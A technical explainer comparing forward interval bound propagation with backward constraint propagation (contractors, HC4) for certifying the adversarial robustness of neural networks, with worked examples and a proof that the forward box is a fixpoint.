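# Does backward constraint propagation give tighter robustness certificates than forward interval bound propagation?

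## Certified robustness and why interval bounds are loose

Robustness certification means proving that no small change to an input can change a neural network's answer. The general method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with a range for every input value and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the outputs. If the output ranges exclude a wrong answer, the network is robust. IBP often fails to certify a robust network because the ranges become wider than necessary along the way. Constraint solving, the field that studies how to narrow down the values of variables under given conditions, typically tightens wide ranges with operations called contractors. These also carry information from the output back toward the input, and the solver repeats both directions until nothing changes. How many additional certificates this backward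 step yields, if any, and how much computation it takes depend a good deal on why the forward bounds are loose.

### Perturbations, margins and certificates

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input that makes the classifier pick the wrong class. In the usual setting, the adversary may change each input value independently by at most a radius ε, so the permitted inputs form a box around the original input. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the box has 3,072 dimensions, and common choices of ε are 2/255 and 8/255, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

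A failed attack does not show that a network is safe on such a box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with handwritten digits. A strong gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no perturbation of size 0.1 that made a small network misclassify a particular image of an eight. Exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify it as a two.

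Verification uses margins. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class, so a problem with ten classes has nine margins. The network is robust on the box exactly when every margin is positive everywhere in it. A robustness certificate is a proof of this, usually a lower bound above zero for each margin. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, therefore treats verification as the minimisation problem of finding the smallest value that the margin takes on the box. Some papers, such as *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023), subtract in the opposite order and look for an upper bound below zero, which is equivalent.

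A verification method is sound if it never certifies an input for which an adversarial perturbation exists. It is complete if it also certifies every input for which none exists. An incomplete method may fail to certify an input either because the network is vulnerable or because the bound is too loose, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which. Li and colleagues explain that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers by zero). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method certifies. Forward IBP is sound and incomplete, and adding contractors keeps it sound. Comparing forward IBP with and without contractors therefore means measuring how many robust inputs each fails to certify and how long each takes.

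### The forward pass

Write the interval of each neuron as a centre μ and a radius r, with ends μ − r and μ + r. An affine layer computes Wx + b, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant for each neuron. It takes the box with centre μ and radius r to the box with

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The second formula describes the worst case. Shifting one input by up to its radius shifts the output by up to that radius times the size of the weight, and since the inputs of a box vary independently, all these shifts can push in the same direction at once. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with both inputs in [−0.1, 0.1]. Its centre is 1, its radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and its interval is [0.5, 1.5].

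Bounds are even easier to compute for activation functions. A monotone function h, one that never decreases as its input grows, maps the interval [l, u] to [h(l), h(u)]. For example, ReLU maps [−1, 3] to [0, 3].

The centre-and-radius form needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, compared with four when working directly with the interval's endpoints. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, for a network with l layers of w neurons, computation grows as l·w² for IBP, as l·w³ for methods that propagate linear functions instead of intervals, and exponentially in l·w in the worst case for complete methods. Because IBP needs so little computation, it is also used in training. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to make the IBP bound tight, and at ε = 8/255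 on CIFAR-10 they reduced the share of test images without a certificate from 78.22% to 67.96%.

Every interval in the pass contains all the values that its neuron takes on the input box, because this holds for the input and each layer preserves it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) state this formally in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. The intervals for all neurons together make up the forward box.

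Interval bounds give a tighter margin when the class scores are subtracted before they are bounded. Suppose that a hidden neuron h lies in [0, 2], the correct class has score 3h + 1 and a wrong class has score 2h. Bounding the scores first gives [1, 7] and [0, 4], so the margin lies in [−3, 7], which is too loose to certify the prediction. Subtracting first gives a margin of h + 1, which lies in [1, 3], so the correct class is certified to score higher than the wrong one. Gowal and colleagues subtract first by merging the last affine layer with the margin, which takes almost no extra computation.

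### The dependency problem

When one quantity occurs several times in a calculation, interval arithmetic treats the occurrences as independent, and the result is too wide. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. The trick with the last layer removes a small instance of it, but simple subtraction doesn't work inside the network, because a nonlinear layer separates the occurrences.

Two identical neurons show why interval bounds are loose. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), so both neurons lie in [0, 2]. The difference h₁ − h₂ is always 0, but forward IBP bounds it by [−2, 2] because it combines the smallest value of one neuron with the largest value of the other. Suppose the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 1. It equals 1 for every input, so the prediction never changes, yet the forward bound is [−1, 3] and gives no certificate. Merging the last layer does not help, since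 h₁ and h₂ are separate neurons with separate intervals.

Identical neurons may be rare in trained networks, but partial overlap is common because all the neurons in a fully connected layer take the same inputs. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) adds the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [−5, 9], but the x and y terms cancel, leaving 2 + z, which has range [1, 3]. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) describes a small ReLU network whose output has an interval upper bound of 5. To reach that bound, one hidden neuron would have to equal 5 while another equals 6, and no permitted input produces both.

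Mirman and colleagues proved limits on how far a well-chosen network can avoid loose interval bounds. They consider points on a line, each 2 away from the next, with alternating labels, and require a certificate of radius α around each. For any α up to 1, no ReLU network with a single hidden layer allows interval analysis to certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. With α = 1/2, that means nine points, even though the intervals around neighbouring points are separated by a gap of 1. Some single-hidden-layer ReLU networks are robust on these data, but interval analysis cannot prove it. A second theorem shows that, for networks of any depth and shape, interval analysis always fails to prove some true robustness statement with as few as three points. This result is more general but perhaps less relevant in practice, since it requires certificates on regions that come right up against each other.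 Both theorems concern only the forward pass, so they leave open what a backward pass could recover.

### The wrapping effect

For a single affine layer, the formulas above give the smallest box that contains the layer's outputs. The outputs do not fill this box, but interval propagation computes the next layer's bounds over all of it, so those bounds can be loose.

If a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ from two inputs in [−1, 1], the reachable pairs (y₁, y₂) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The smallest enclosing box is the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], which has twice the area. If the next layer adds the two neurons, forward IBP uses the box's corners (−2, −2) and (2, 2) to bound y₁ + y₂ by [−4, 4]. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. The corner (2, 2) is unreachable because it would need x₁ = 2, which is outside the input box.

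This looseness is called the wrapping effect, and it arises when an axis-aligned box encloses a tilted or curved set at each step. The name comes from the study of dynamical systems, where a solver encloses the state in a fresh box at every time step. The wrapping effect overlaps with the dependency problem, and the example could illustrate either because x₁ occurs twice in the sum y₁ + y₂. Thinking in terms of wrapping makes the effect of depth easier to see.

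Krukowski and colleagues calculated how much IBP widens intervals in random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect the set without stretching it. With n neurons per layer, re-boxing after each layer multiplies the width by roughly 0.8√n, so the factor after k layers is (0.8√n)ᵏ. The smallest box around the true output is only about 0.8√n times as wide as the input box, regardless of the number of layers. With five layers of 100 neurons, IBP intervals are about 32,000 times as wide as the input intervals, while the smallest box is about 8 times as wide. The theorem covers linear networks with random weights, and it is a poor guide to a particular trained network, where ReLUs cut off part of each interval and training shapes the weights. Measurements on trained networks also show large gaps, though their size depends heavily on how the network was trained.

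### Linear bounds and splitting

Researchers have mostly tried to reduce this looseness with tighter relaxations of the ReLU and by splitting the problem into cases, rather than with contraction. Experiments with backward propagation often include one or both of these methods, so their effects need to be separated from the effect of contraction.

Consider a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0; in both cases it is stable, and a linear function describes it exactly. An unstable unit has l < 0 < u, and its graph has a kink. The triangle relaxation replaces the graph by the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). An output h then has to satisfy

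h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), no convex description of a single ReLU can be tighter than the triangle if only the interval [l, u] is known. The triangle has area ½|l|u, which shrinks quickly as the interval narrows. For example, narrowing [−2, 2] to [−1, 1] cuts the area from 2 to 0.5.

CROWN and DeepPoly use linear bound propagation, which bounds each ReLU with one straight line below it and one above. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes. The later α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*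 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation, which starts with the margin written as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. To get a lower bound, the method replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. Substituting the preceding affine layer and collecting terms then gives a weighted sum over the layer before. These steps repeat until the bound is a linear function of the input, a·x + b, whose minimum over the input box is at a corner determined by the signs of a.

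Terms cancel when the method collects them, but interval arithmetic prevents this cancellation. In the diamond example, y₁ + y₂ becomes 2x₁, which gives the exact bound [−2, 2]. The twin neurons are stable, so their difference becomes (x + 1) − (x + 1) = 0.

Linear bound propagation runs backward from the output to the input, but it is not backward constraint propagation in the sense of contractors, because it uses no assumption about the output and narrows no interval along the way.

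The method still needs an interval for every unstable neuron before it can draw the two lines. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish the loss that comes from the lines themselves from a geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the reachable values in too large a set. They find that, for one layer of ReLUs over a given box, α-CROWN with the best slopes loses nothing from the lines themselves. The remaining loss is geometric, because the lines must hold at every point of the box, including points that the network never reaches. Anything that shrinks the box might therefore reduce this loss.

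Branch and bound splits a verification problem into cases, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. It can split the input box, or it can split on an unstable neuron and treat positive and negative inputs to that neuron separately. In the diamond example, halving the range of x₂ improves the forward bound on y₁ + y₂ from [−4, 4] to [−3, 3] in both halves, and halving again improves it to [−2.5, 2.5]. The bound approaches the true range, but the number of cases doubles each time. Halving the range of x₁ first would gain nothing overall, which is why verifiers choose splits carefully. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that splitting on a neuron may not improve the bounds, because plain linear bound propagation bounds each neuron independently and cannot pass on the condition that the split imposes. A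 refinement called β-CROWN builds the condition into the bound through Lagrange multipliers.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, using the same problems and time limits for all of them and, in recent editions, hardware of equal cost. Verifiers earn ten points for each correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for each wrong answer. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, won every edition from 2021 to 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again in 2026, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track.

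In the main track of the same edition, Agate combined plain IBP with splitting of the input box and proved 254 properties. SuperSimple used linear bound propagation without splitting and proved 544. The winner used both linear bounds and splitting and proved 1,982. This order is consistent with the two examples above, but the comparison is not controlled, because the tools ran on different selections of problems and Agate was an early, unfinished implementation.

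Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, runs out of time on some images when the networks were trained to be certifiable. Ladner and colleagues report a test with six such networks, 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided, including 1,433 for the hardest network, a wide CIFAR-10 model at ε = 2/255. That network classifies 85.37% of unperturbed test images correctly but has certificates for 60.28%, so a way to tighten its bounds with little compute would be useful.

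## How constraints are propagated backward through a network

Forward IBP treats every input in the box alike, although only an input with a margin of zero or less would invalidate the certificate. Backward propagation assumes that such an input exists and works out, layer by layer, which values the network's neurons could take for that input. If no values remain, no such input exists and the network is robust. The method comes from constraint solving, where its basic unit is called a contractor.

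### Contractors

A constraint solver for real numbers keeps an interval for each variable and shrinks the intervals by applying one constraint after another. Chabert and Jaulin (2009), in *Contractor Programming*, define a contractor for a constraint as a function C that turns a box into a box and has two properties:

- C(B) ⊆ B for every box B, so the box never grows (contractance).
- Every point of B outside C(B) violates the constraint, so C never removes a solution (completeness).

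"Completeness" means something different here than in verification. A complete contractor keeps all solutions, which makes the verifier built on it sound, but that verifier may still fail to certify a robust input.

If x = eʸ, with x in [1, 20] and y in [−1, 2], then eʸ lies between about 0.37 and 7.39, so x shrinks to [1, 7.39]. Solving for y gives y = ln x, which cannot be negative when x is at least 1, so y shrinks to [0, 2]. The first step uses the bounds on y to tighten those on x, the second does the reverse, and both are needed to get the smaller box.

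A contractor is monotone if a smaller starting box never leads to a larger result, that is, if B ⊆ B′ implies C(B) ⊆ C(B′). It is minimal if C(B) is the smallest box that contains all the solutions in B. The contractor for x = eʸ is both monotone and minimal.

Chabert and Jaulin note that applying contractors in sequence, intersecting their results or repeating them always gives another contractor, so contractors for single neurons can be combined into one for a whole network. The combined contractor may not be minimal, even if each of its parts is. Suppose x and y both lie in [−1, 1], with the constraints y = x and y = −x. The only solution is (0, 0), but each constraint alone allows every value of x and y in [−1, 1], so a minimal contractor for either one leaves the box unchanged. The box is therefore a fixpoint, meaning that no available contractor can shrink it.

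The simplest contractor that Chabert and Jaulin describe evaluates an expression over the box and checks whether the result is compatible with the constraint. It returns the empty box if the result is incompatible and leaves the box unchanged otherwise. Forward IBP is a contractor of this kind for the constraint "margin ≤ 0". The question is how much it helps to also remove parts of the box.

### Forward and backward through one expression

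The standard way to contract a longer expression is HC4, introduced in *Revising Hull and Box Consistency* (Benhamou et al., 1999). HC4 first sweeps forward through the expression, computing an interval for every intermediate result. It then sweeps backward, inverting the operations one at a time to narrow the variables' intervals.

Goualard and Granvilliers, in *Directional Consistency for Continuous Numerical Constraints*, illustrate the procedure on the constraint 2x = z − y². Suppose that x lies in [0, 10], y in [−5, 5] and z in [0, 9]. The forward sweep puts 2x in [0, 20], y² in [0, 25] and z − y² in [−25, 9]. The two sides are equal, so both must lie in the overlap, [0, 9]. The backward sweep starts from this overlap:

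- 2x in [0, 9] gives x in [0, 4.5].
- y² equals z minus a number in [0, 9], so it is at most 9, which gives y in [−3, 3].
- z equals y² plus a number in [0, 9], which does not narrow its interval.

Goualard and Granvilliers prove that if every variable occurs only once in a constraint, one forward and one backward sweep reach the fixpoint for the operations in it. The number of steps grows linearly with the length of the constraint. With the older method, which treats each operation as a separate constraint and revisits them in no particular order, it can grow with the square of the length.

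If a variable occurs several times, the guarantee fails because of the dependency problem. Repeated variables can also make solving much slower. When Goualard and Granvilliers rewrote one benchmark system of quadratic equations so that each variable occurred once in each equation, solving took less than 1/500 of the time.

With several constraints, the solver applies HC4 to each in turn and returns to a constraint whenever another one has narrowed one of its variables. The contractors are all monotone, so the order affects the speed but not the fixpoint. Goualard and Granvilliers tested a variant that repeats HC4 on one constraint until nothing changes before moving to the next. It was slower on all four of their benchmarks, which is some reason to sweep through a whole network rather than repeat HC4 on each layer until its bounds stop changing.

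### The network as a list of constraints

A network can be written as a list of constraints. Each neuron in an affine layer gives one equation, z = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b, where the h's are the previous layer's outputs. Each activation gives another, h = ReLU(z) or h = sigmoid(z), and the input box gives the initial intervals. A final affine equation defines the margin m, with the subtraction of scores merged into the last layer as before.

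Mixed-integer solvers use a similar list. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes each ReLU with an additional variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Interval solvers need no such variables, as *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* points out, and they extend easily to activations that are not piecewise linear.

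Each neuron of the preceding layer occurs only once in an affine row, so HC4 is minimal for a single row. But the same neuron also occurs in every other row of its layer, and the solver processes these rows one at a time, as it did with y = x and y = −x. *A New Propagator for Two-Layer Neural Networks in Empirical Model Learning* (Lombardi and Gualandi, 2013) identifies this as the drawback of handling each neuron as a separate constraint. The encoding is simple, but it doesn't take the whole network into account, and its bounds may be weak.

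The remaining constraint is the negated property, m ≤ 0. With ten classes, an input is misclassified if at least one of the nine margins is zero or less. A box cannot represent "at least one", and imposing all nine conditions together would wrongly exclude inputs for which only one margin is zero or less. So the solver checks one wrong class at a time and issues a certificate only if it refutes m ≤ 0 for all nine.

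### Backward rules for a layer

To go backward through an affine row, isolate one term and bound the others. Suppose that z = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b has to lie in [p, q]. For the k-th term, let Lₖ and Uₖ be the smallest and largest values that the other terms can add up to on their current intervals. Then

p − b − Uₖ ≤ wₖhₖ ≤ q − b − Lₖ.

Dividing by wₖ gives an interval for hₖ, with the ends swapped if wₖ is negative. The solver intersects this interval with the one it already has and repeats the calculation for every row in which hₖ appears. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) proves that the rule is sound as part of a method for finding all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs.

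Consider the margin row m = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1 with h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 3]. Its forward interval is [−2, 3], so forward IBP gives no certificate. Now impose m ≤ 0:

- Isolating h₂ gives h₂ = 2h₁ + 1 − m. Since h₁ ≥ 0 and m ≤ 0, h₂ is at least 1, and its interval shrinks to [1, 3].
- Isolating h₁ gives 2h₁ = m + h₂ − 1. Since m ≤ 0 and h₂ ≤ 3, the right-hand side is at most 2, so h₁ ≤ 1, which was already known.

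Repeating the step changes nothing, because the limit on h₁ depends on the upper bound of h₂, the limit on h₂ depends on the lower bound of h₁, and neither bound has changed.

A shorter calculation gives the same result. Let L be the smallest value of the whole row on the current intervals. Under the condition z ≤ q, the row has a slack of s = q − L, and each hₖ must lie within s/|wₖ| of the endpoint that makes its term smallest. For a margin row with q = 0, the slack is the shortfall, which is how far the forward lower bound on the margin is below zero. Here the shortfall is 2, so h₁ can be at most 2/2 = 1 above its lower end of 0, and h₂ at most 2/1 = 2 below its upper end of 3. An interval no wider than its limit does not shrink, so a large shortfall can leave every interval unchanged. The same method handles the condition z ≥ p, measuring from the opposite endpoints.

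For a ReLU, h = max(0, z), an upper limit on h also applies to z, so h ≤ q gives z ≤ q. A lower limit on h applies to z only if it is positive, because every negative z gives h = 0. Forets and Schilling (2023) derive these rules in *The inverse problem for neural networks* by inverting the sloped piece of the function directly and treating the flat piece separately. Every z on the flat piece remains possible if the interval for h contains 0, and none does otherwise.

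In the example, suppose h₂ = ReLU(z₂) with z₂ in [−2, 3]. Raising the lower bound of h₂ to 1 narrows z₂ to [1, 3], which makes the unit stable for the rest of the calculation. Lowering the upper bound of h₂ to 1 instead would have narrowed z₂ only to [−2, 1], leaving the unit unstable.

The sigmoid h = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is strictly increasing, so both ends of an interval for h can be mapped back to ends of an interval for z. The inverse is z = ln(h/(1 − h)), which takes [0.5, 0.9] to about [0, 2.20]. An end at exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite z, so it doesn't limit z. For increasing activations whose inverse has no simple formula, Albool and Shoukry find each endpoint by repeatedly halving a bracket around it, 60 times in their experiments. They keep the outer end of the final bracket, so the interval may be slightly too wide but is never too narrow.

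### The two-way algorithm

Two-way propagation alternates these backward rules with the forward pass. For one wrong class and a threshold t, which is 0 for an ordinary certificate, the procedure is:

```
compute the forward box, including the interval of the margin m
intersect the interval of m with (−∞, t]
if it is empty: stop, "margin > t" is proved

repeat:
    backward: use the margin row to narrow the last hidden layer
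              for each hidden layer, from last to first:
                  invert the activation to narrow each z
                  use every affine row to narrow the layer before
                  (for the first hidden layer: the inputs)
    forward:  for each layer, from first to last:
                  recompute each interval
                  intersect it with the current one
              do the same for m
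    if any interval became empty: stop, "margin > t" is proved
until no interval shrank noticeably, or the round limit is reached
stop, undecided
```

Without its intersections, the forward pass would overwrite any limit on a hidden neuron that the backward pass could not translate into a limit on the inputs.

The twin neurons from the previous section illustrate the full procedure. They compute h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + 1) for x in [−1, 1], and forward IBP bounds the margin m = h₁ − h₂ + 1 by [−1, 3]. Imposing m ≤ 0 gives h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≥ 1. Propagating these limits back through the ReLUs gives x + 1 ≤ 1 and x + 1 ≥ 1, leaving only x = 0. The next forward pass computes h₁ = h₂ = 1 and m = 1, which contradicts m ≤ 0. No input in the interval therefore satisfies m ≤ 0, and the network is certified after one round.

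The backward pass recovers part of the connection between h₁ and h₂, because each neuron separately limits the same input x, but like the forward pass, it does not record that h₁ and h₂ are equal.

On other networks, propagation never reaches a fixpoint in exact arithmetic. An example is the same margin row, 2h₁ − h₂ + 1, with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(3x) and x in [0, 1]. The true margin is 1 − x, which is zero at x = 1, so that point is a violation and the box must not become empty. The first round raises the lower bound of x to 1/3, the second to 5/9 and the third to 19/27. After n rounds the bound is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

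On a computer the process must end, because an interval contains only finitely many floating-point numbers. Goualard and Granvilliers' worst-case bound is proportional to how many there are, so it is too large to be a useful time limit. Implementations therefore stop earlier. Chabert and Jaulin's software skips follow-up work when a reduction is too small to matter, and Albool and Shoukry fix the maximum number of rounds in advance. Stopping early is safe because every intermediate box still contains all the violating inputs. An implementation also has to round each endpoint outward, which ordinary neural-network software does not do.

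The backward pass computes two candidate limits per weight, so one round takes on the order of l·w² operations for l layers of w neurons, the same order as forward IBP. The count stays at this order because the slack calculation finds L once per row and reuses it for every term. Chabert and Jaulin likewise observe that, in general, HC4 takes barely longer to contract all the variables of a constraint than to contract one.

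Two-way propagation still takes considerably more computation in total. Forward IBP bounds all nine margins in a single pass, while two-way propagation needs a separate run for each wrong class that the forward pass does not rule out. With nine such classes and ten rounds each, one image takes 90 rounds. The backward step through an affine layer also takes a minimum or maximum over rows where a matrix product takes a sum, so it cannot simply use the fast matrix routines that forward IBP relies on.

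### Why an empty box is a certificate

Suppose some permitted input has m ≤ 0. Its neuron values satisfy every constraint in the list and lie in the forward box. By completeness, no contractor removes them, so they also lie in every later box. If a box is empty, then, no such input exists. Ruling out such inputs for every wrong class proves robustness.

The argument is older than robustness certification. Thrun used it in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994) to prove rules of the form "every input in this box belongs to class C". He added the opposite of the conclusion as a constraint, narrowed the intervals forward and backward, and accepted the rule if the intervals became inconsistent. He narrowed each layer's intervals by linear programming, which considers all the layer's rows together and can give tighter intervals than the row-by-row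 rule. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) applies the same refutation to networks that schedule computing jobs, also using linear constraints instead of plain intervals.

If the box does not become empty, the result is inconclusive, and the remaining intervals are valid only for inputs with m ≤ 0. For example, after one round on the network with margin 1 − x, the interval for h₂ is [1, 3]. The permitted input x = 0 gives h₂ = 0, which is outside this interval, but its margin is 1, so the assumption m ≤ 0 excludes it. A verifier that carried [1, 3] over to the next wrong class could produce false certificates, so it has to start each class again from the forward box.

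Within this limit, the remaining box is useful because its input part contains every input for which the wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. A search for a counterexample, or a verifier that splits the problem into cases, can therefore ignore all other inputs.

### A numerical bound on the margin

An empty box at t = 0 proves that the margin is positive, but not how large it is. Comparing the tightness of two methods requires a numerical lower bound on the margin, which two-way propagation can provide by varying the threshold t. If imposing "margin ≤ t" leaves an empty box, the margin exceeds t on the whole input box. The best lower bound this method gives is the supremum of all such t.

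Bisection finds the tightest lower bound on the margin that the two-way algorithm can prove. The search starts with the forward lower bound as its lower end. Its upper end is the margin at any actual input, because no sound method can refute a value that the network attains. Each run of the two-way algorithm halves the gap. For the twin neurons, the search starts between −1 and 1, and eight runs narrow the gap to less than 0.01.

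Bisection works because a smaller threshold t gives a smaller starting interval for m. If one threshold leads to an empty box, every lower threshold does too, provided the number of rounds is the same. A rule that stops when progress slows can break this monotonicity, since different thresholds may then get different numbers of rounds. Bisection might then miss the best value, but any t it refutes is still a valid bound.

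For the twin neurons, the bound can be worked out by hand. After n rounds it is (2n − 1)/(2n + 1), while the true margin is 1:

| Rounds | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (forward IBP) | −1 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 5/7 |
| 100 | 199/201 |

One round is enough to prove that the margin is positive, but it takes 100 rounds to get a bound within 0.01 of the margin's true value. The apparent benefit of the backward pass can therefore depend on whether an experiment counts certificates or measures how tight the bounds are, and on how many rounds it allows.

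Constraint solvers have long used the same kind of search, called shaving. As Chabert and Jaulin describe it, the solver takes a thin slice at one end of a variable's interval, contracts the box restricted to that slice, and removes the slice if the result is empty. The threshold search does this to the margin, starting at the lower end of its interval.

One run at t = 0 can also improve a negative bound without a search. Let ℓ′ be the lower end of the margin's interval when the algorithm stops undecided. Every input either has a positive margin or lies in the remaining box and has a margin of at least ℓ′. Since ℓ′ is not positive, it is a valid lower bound for all inputs. For the network with margin 1 − x, one round raises this bound from −2 to −4/3. The upper end of the interval need not bound the margin for all inputs, because the algorithm assumed it.

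### Other meanings of "backward"

Two other common calculations run from the output of a network to its input. One is the linear bound propagation of CROWN and DeepPoly, also known as back-substitution, as in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022). Unlike the intervals left after contraction, its bounds hold for every input in the box. The other is backpropagation, which computes the gradients used to train networks. A gradient describes how the margin changes near one input and proves nothing about the rest of the box. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* warns in a footnote against confusing backpropagation with the backward propagation of bounds.

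On the twin neurons, back-substitution gives the exact margin of 1, the gradient of the margin is 0 at every input inside the box, and two-way propagation ends with an empty box.

Some verifiers combine contraction with back-substitution. In each round, Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS computes intervals and linear bounds in a forward phase, contracts backward, and then uses the linear lower bound on the output to narrow the input box again. An improvement over forward IBP could come from the linear bounds, the contraction or both, and only a comparison that switches one of them off can separate the two effects.

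## What can be proved: when the backward pass helps

The definitions alone largely determine when a backward pass can tighten the forward bounds. They imply a condition that we can check from the forward box and that is hard to meet in wide networks. The derivations assume exact arithmetic, contractors that each handle one constraint, a margin merged into a single row, and no splitting. The section ends with the results that change when one of these assumptions fails.

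### The forward box is already a fixpoint

If the solver is given the network and the input box but no constraint on the output, a backward pass does not tighten any bounds, however loose the forward bounds are.

The proof uses support. A value of one variable has support in a constraint if the other variables can take values in their intervals that make the constraint true. *The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation* (Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) gives the example 2x + 2y + 3z = 4, with all three variables in [0, 1]. The value x = 0 has support because y = 1 and z = 2/3 complete a solution. The other five interval ends also have support, so no contractor for this constraint can shrink the box, even though most points in the box are not solutions.

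In the forward box, every value of every neuron has support in every constraint that contains it:

- Take an affine row z = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b and any value of one hₖ. Choose any values for the other h's and compute z. The result lies in the interval for z, because the forward pass made that interval wide enough for all such results.
- Now take any value in the interval for z. The ends of this interval are the smallest and largest values of the sum. The sum is continuous, so some choice of the h's produces every value in between.
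- For an activation such as h = ReLU(z), every z in its interval gives an h in the interval for h, and every h in that interval comes from some z.

A contractor never removes a solution, so no contractor for a single constraint can shrink any of these intervals. The forward box is therefore a fixpoint, and it is the largest one for the given inputs because the forward rules alone shrink any larger box to it. The same argument works for any network of continuous operations if the forward pass computes the exact range of each individual operation.

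Backward propagation can leave loose bounds unchanged, as in the diamond network, where y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ for inputs in [−1, 1]. Forward IBP gives y₁ + y₂ an upper bound of 4, but its true maximum is 2. The value 4 has support in the last row from y₁ = y₂ = 2. In turn, y₁ = 2 has support from x₁ = x₂ = 1, and y₂ = 2 has support from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The supports for y₁ and y₂ require different values of x₂, but no single constraint contains all three variables, so no contractor detects the conflict.

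Handling all the rows of one layer together would not help either. Each choice of the layer's inputs determines all its outputs, and these outputs lie in the forward box, so every value still has support.

Any gain therefore has to come from a constraint that the forward pass did not use, such as the negated property or a split, and that constraint has to exclude some values the forward pass allows. *An Algorithm-Independent Measure of Progress for Linear Constraint Propagation* (2021) states that a linear constraint is redundant if the forward range of its expression lies entirely within the permitted limits, and has no solution if the range lies entirely outside them. For the constraint "margin ≤ 0", the second case is an ordinary IBP certificate. The backward pass matters only when the forward interval of the margin contains both positive and non-positive numbers.

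Even an exact backward method gains nothing from an output limit that excludes no input. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* reports an experiment on ten random networks with three inputs and hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons. The output was limited to [−1, 1], a range that already contained every output. Computing exact bounds for each neuron from the preceding layers alone gave the same average interval widths as also using the later layers and the output limits.

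### Networks in which nothing is shared

The backward pass also can't tighten the bounds in a network where every input and every hidden neuron feeds only one neuron in the next layer. Such a network is a tree, and its forward bounds are already exact.

Mirman and colleagues build every network from a few small operations, one of which copies a value, turning x into the pair (x, x). If x lies in [0, 1], the possible pairs form the diagonal of a square, but interval analysis returns the whole square. The other operations include adding two values, multiplying by a constant and applying the activation. Interval analysis is exact on all of these when the input is a box, so all looseness starts with a copy.

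A tree contains no copies, so the values that enter any neuron depend on separate groups of inputs. Every combination of values in the box is therefore reachable, including the extremes. By induction from the inputs to the output, the interval of the margin is its true range. If the lower end of this range is positive, forward IBP already certifies the network. Otherwise, some permitted input has a margin of zero or less, and no sound method can certify it.

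Trained networks share almost everything, but sharing does not always make the bounds loose. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, work out when it does for networks without activations. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and input radius ε in every direction, the radii of the output are

|W₂W₁| ε for the smallest box around the true outputs, and |W₂| |W₁| ε for forward IBP,

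where ε stands for a vector with this entry repeated. In the first formula, positive and negative terms can cancel before the minus signs disappear. In the diamond network, W₂W₁ is (2, 0), which gives a radius of 2, while |W₂| |W₁| is (2, 2), which gives 4.

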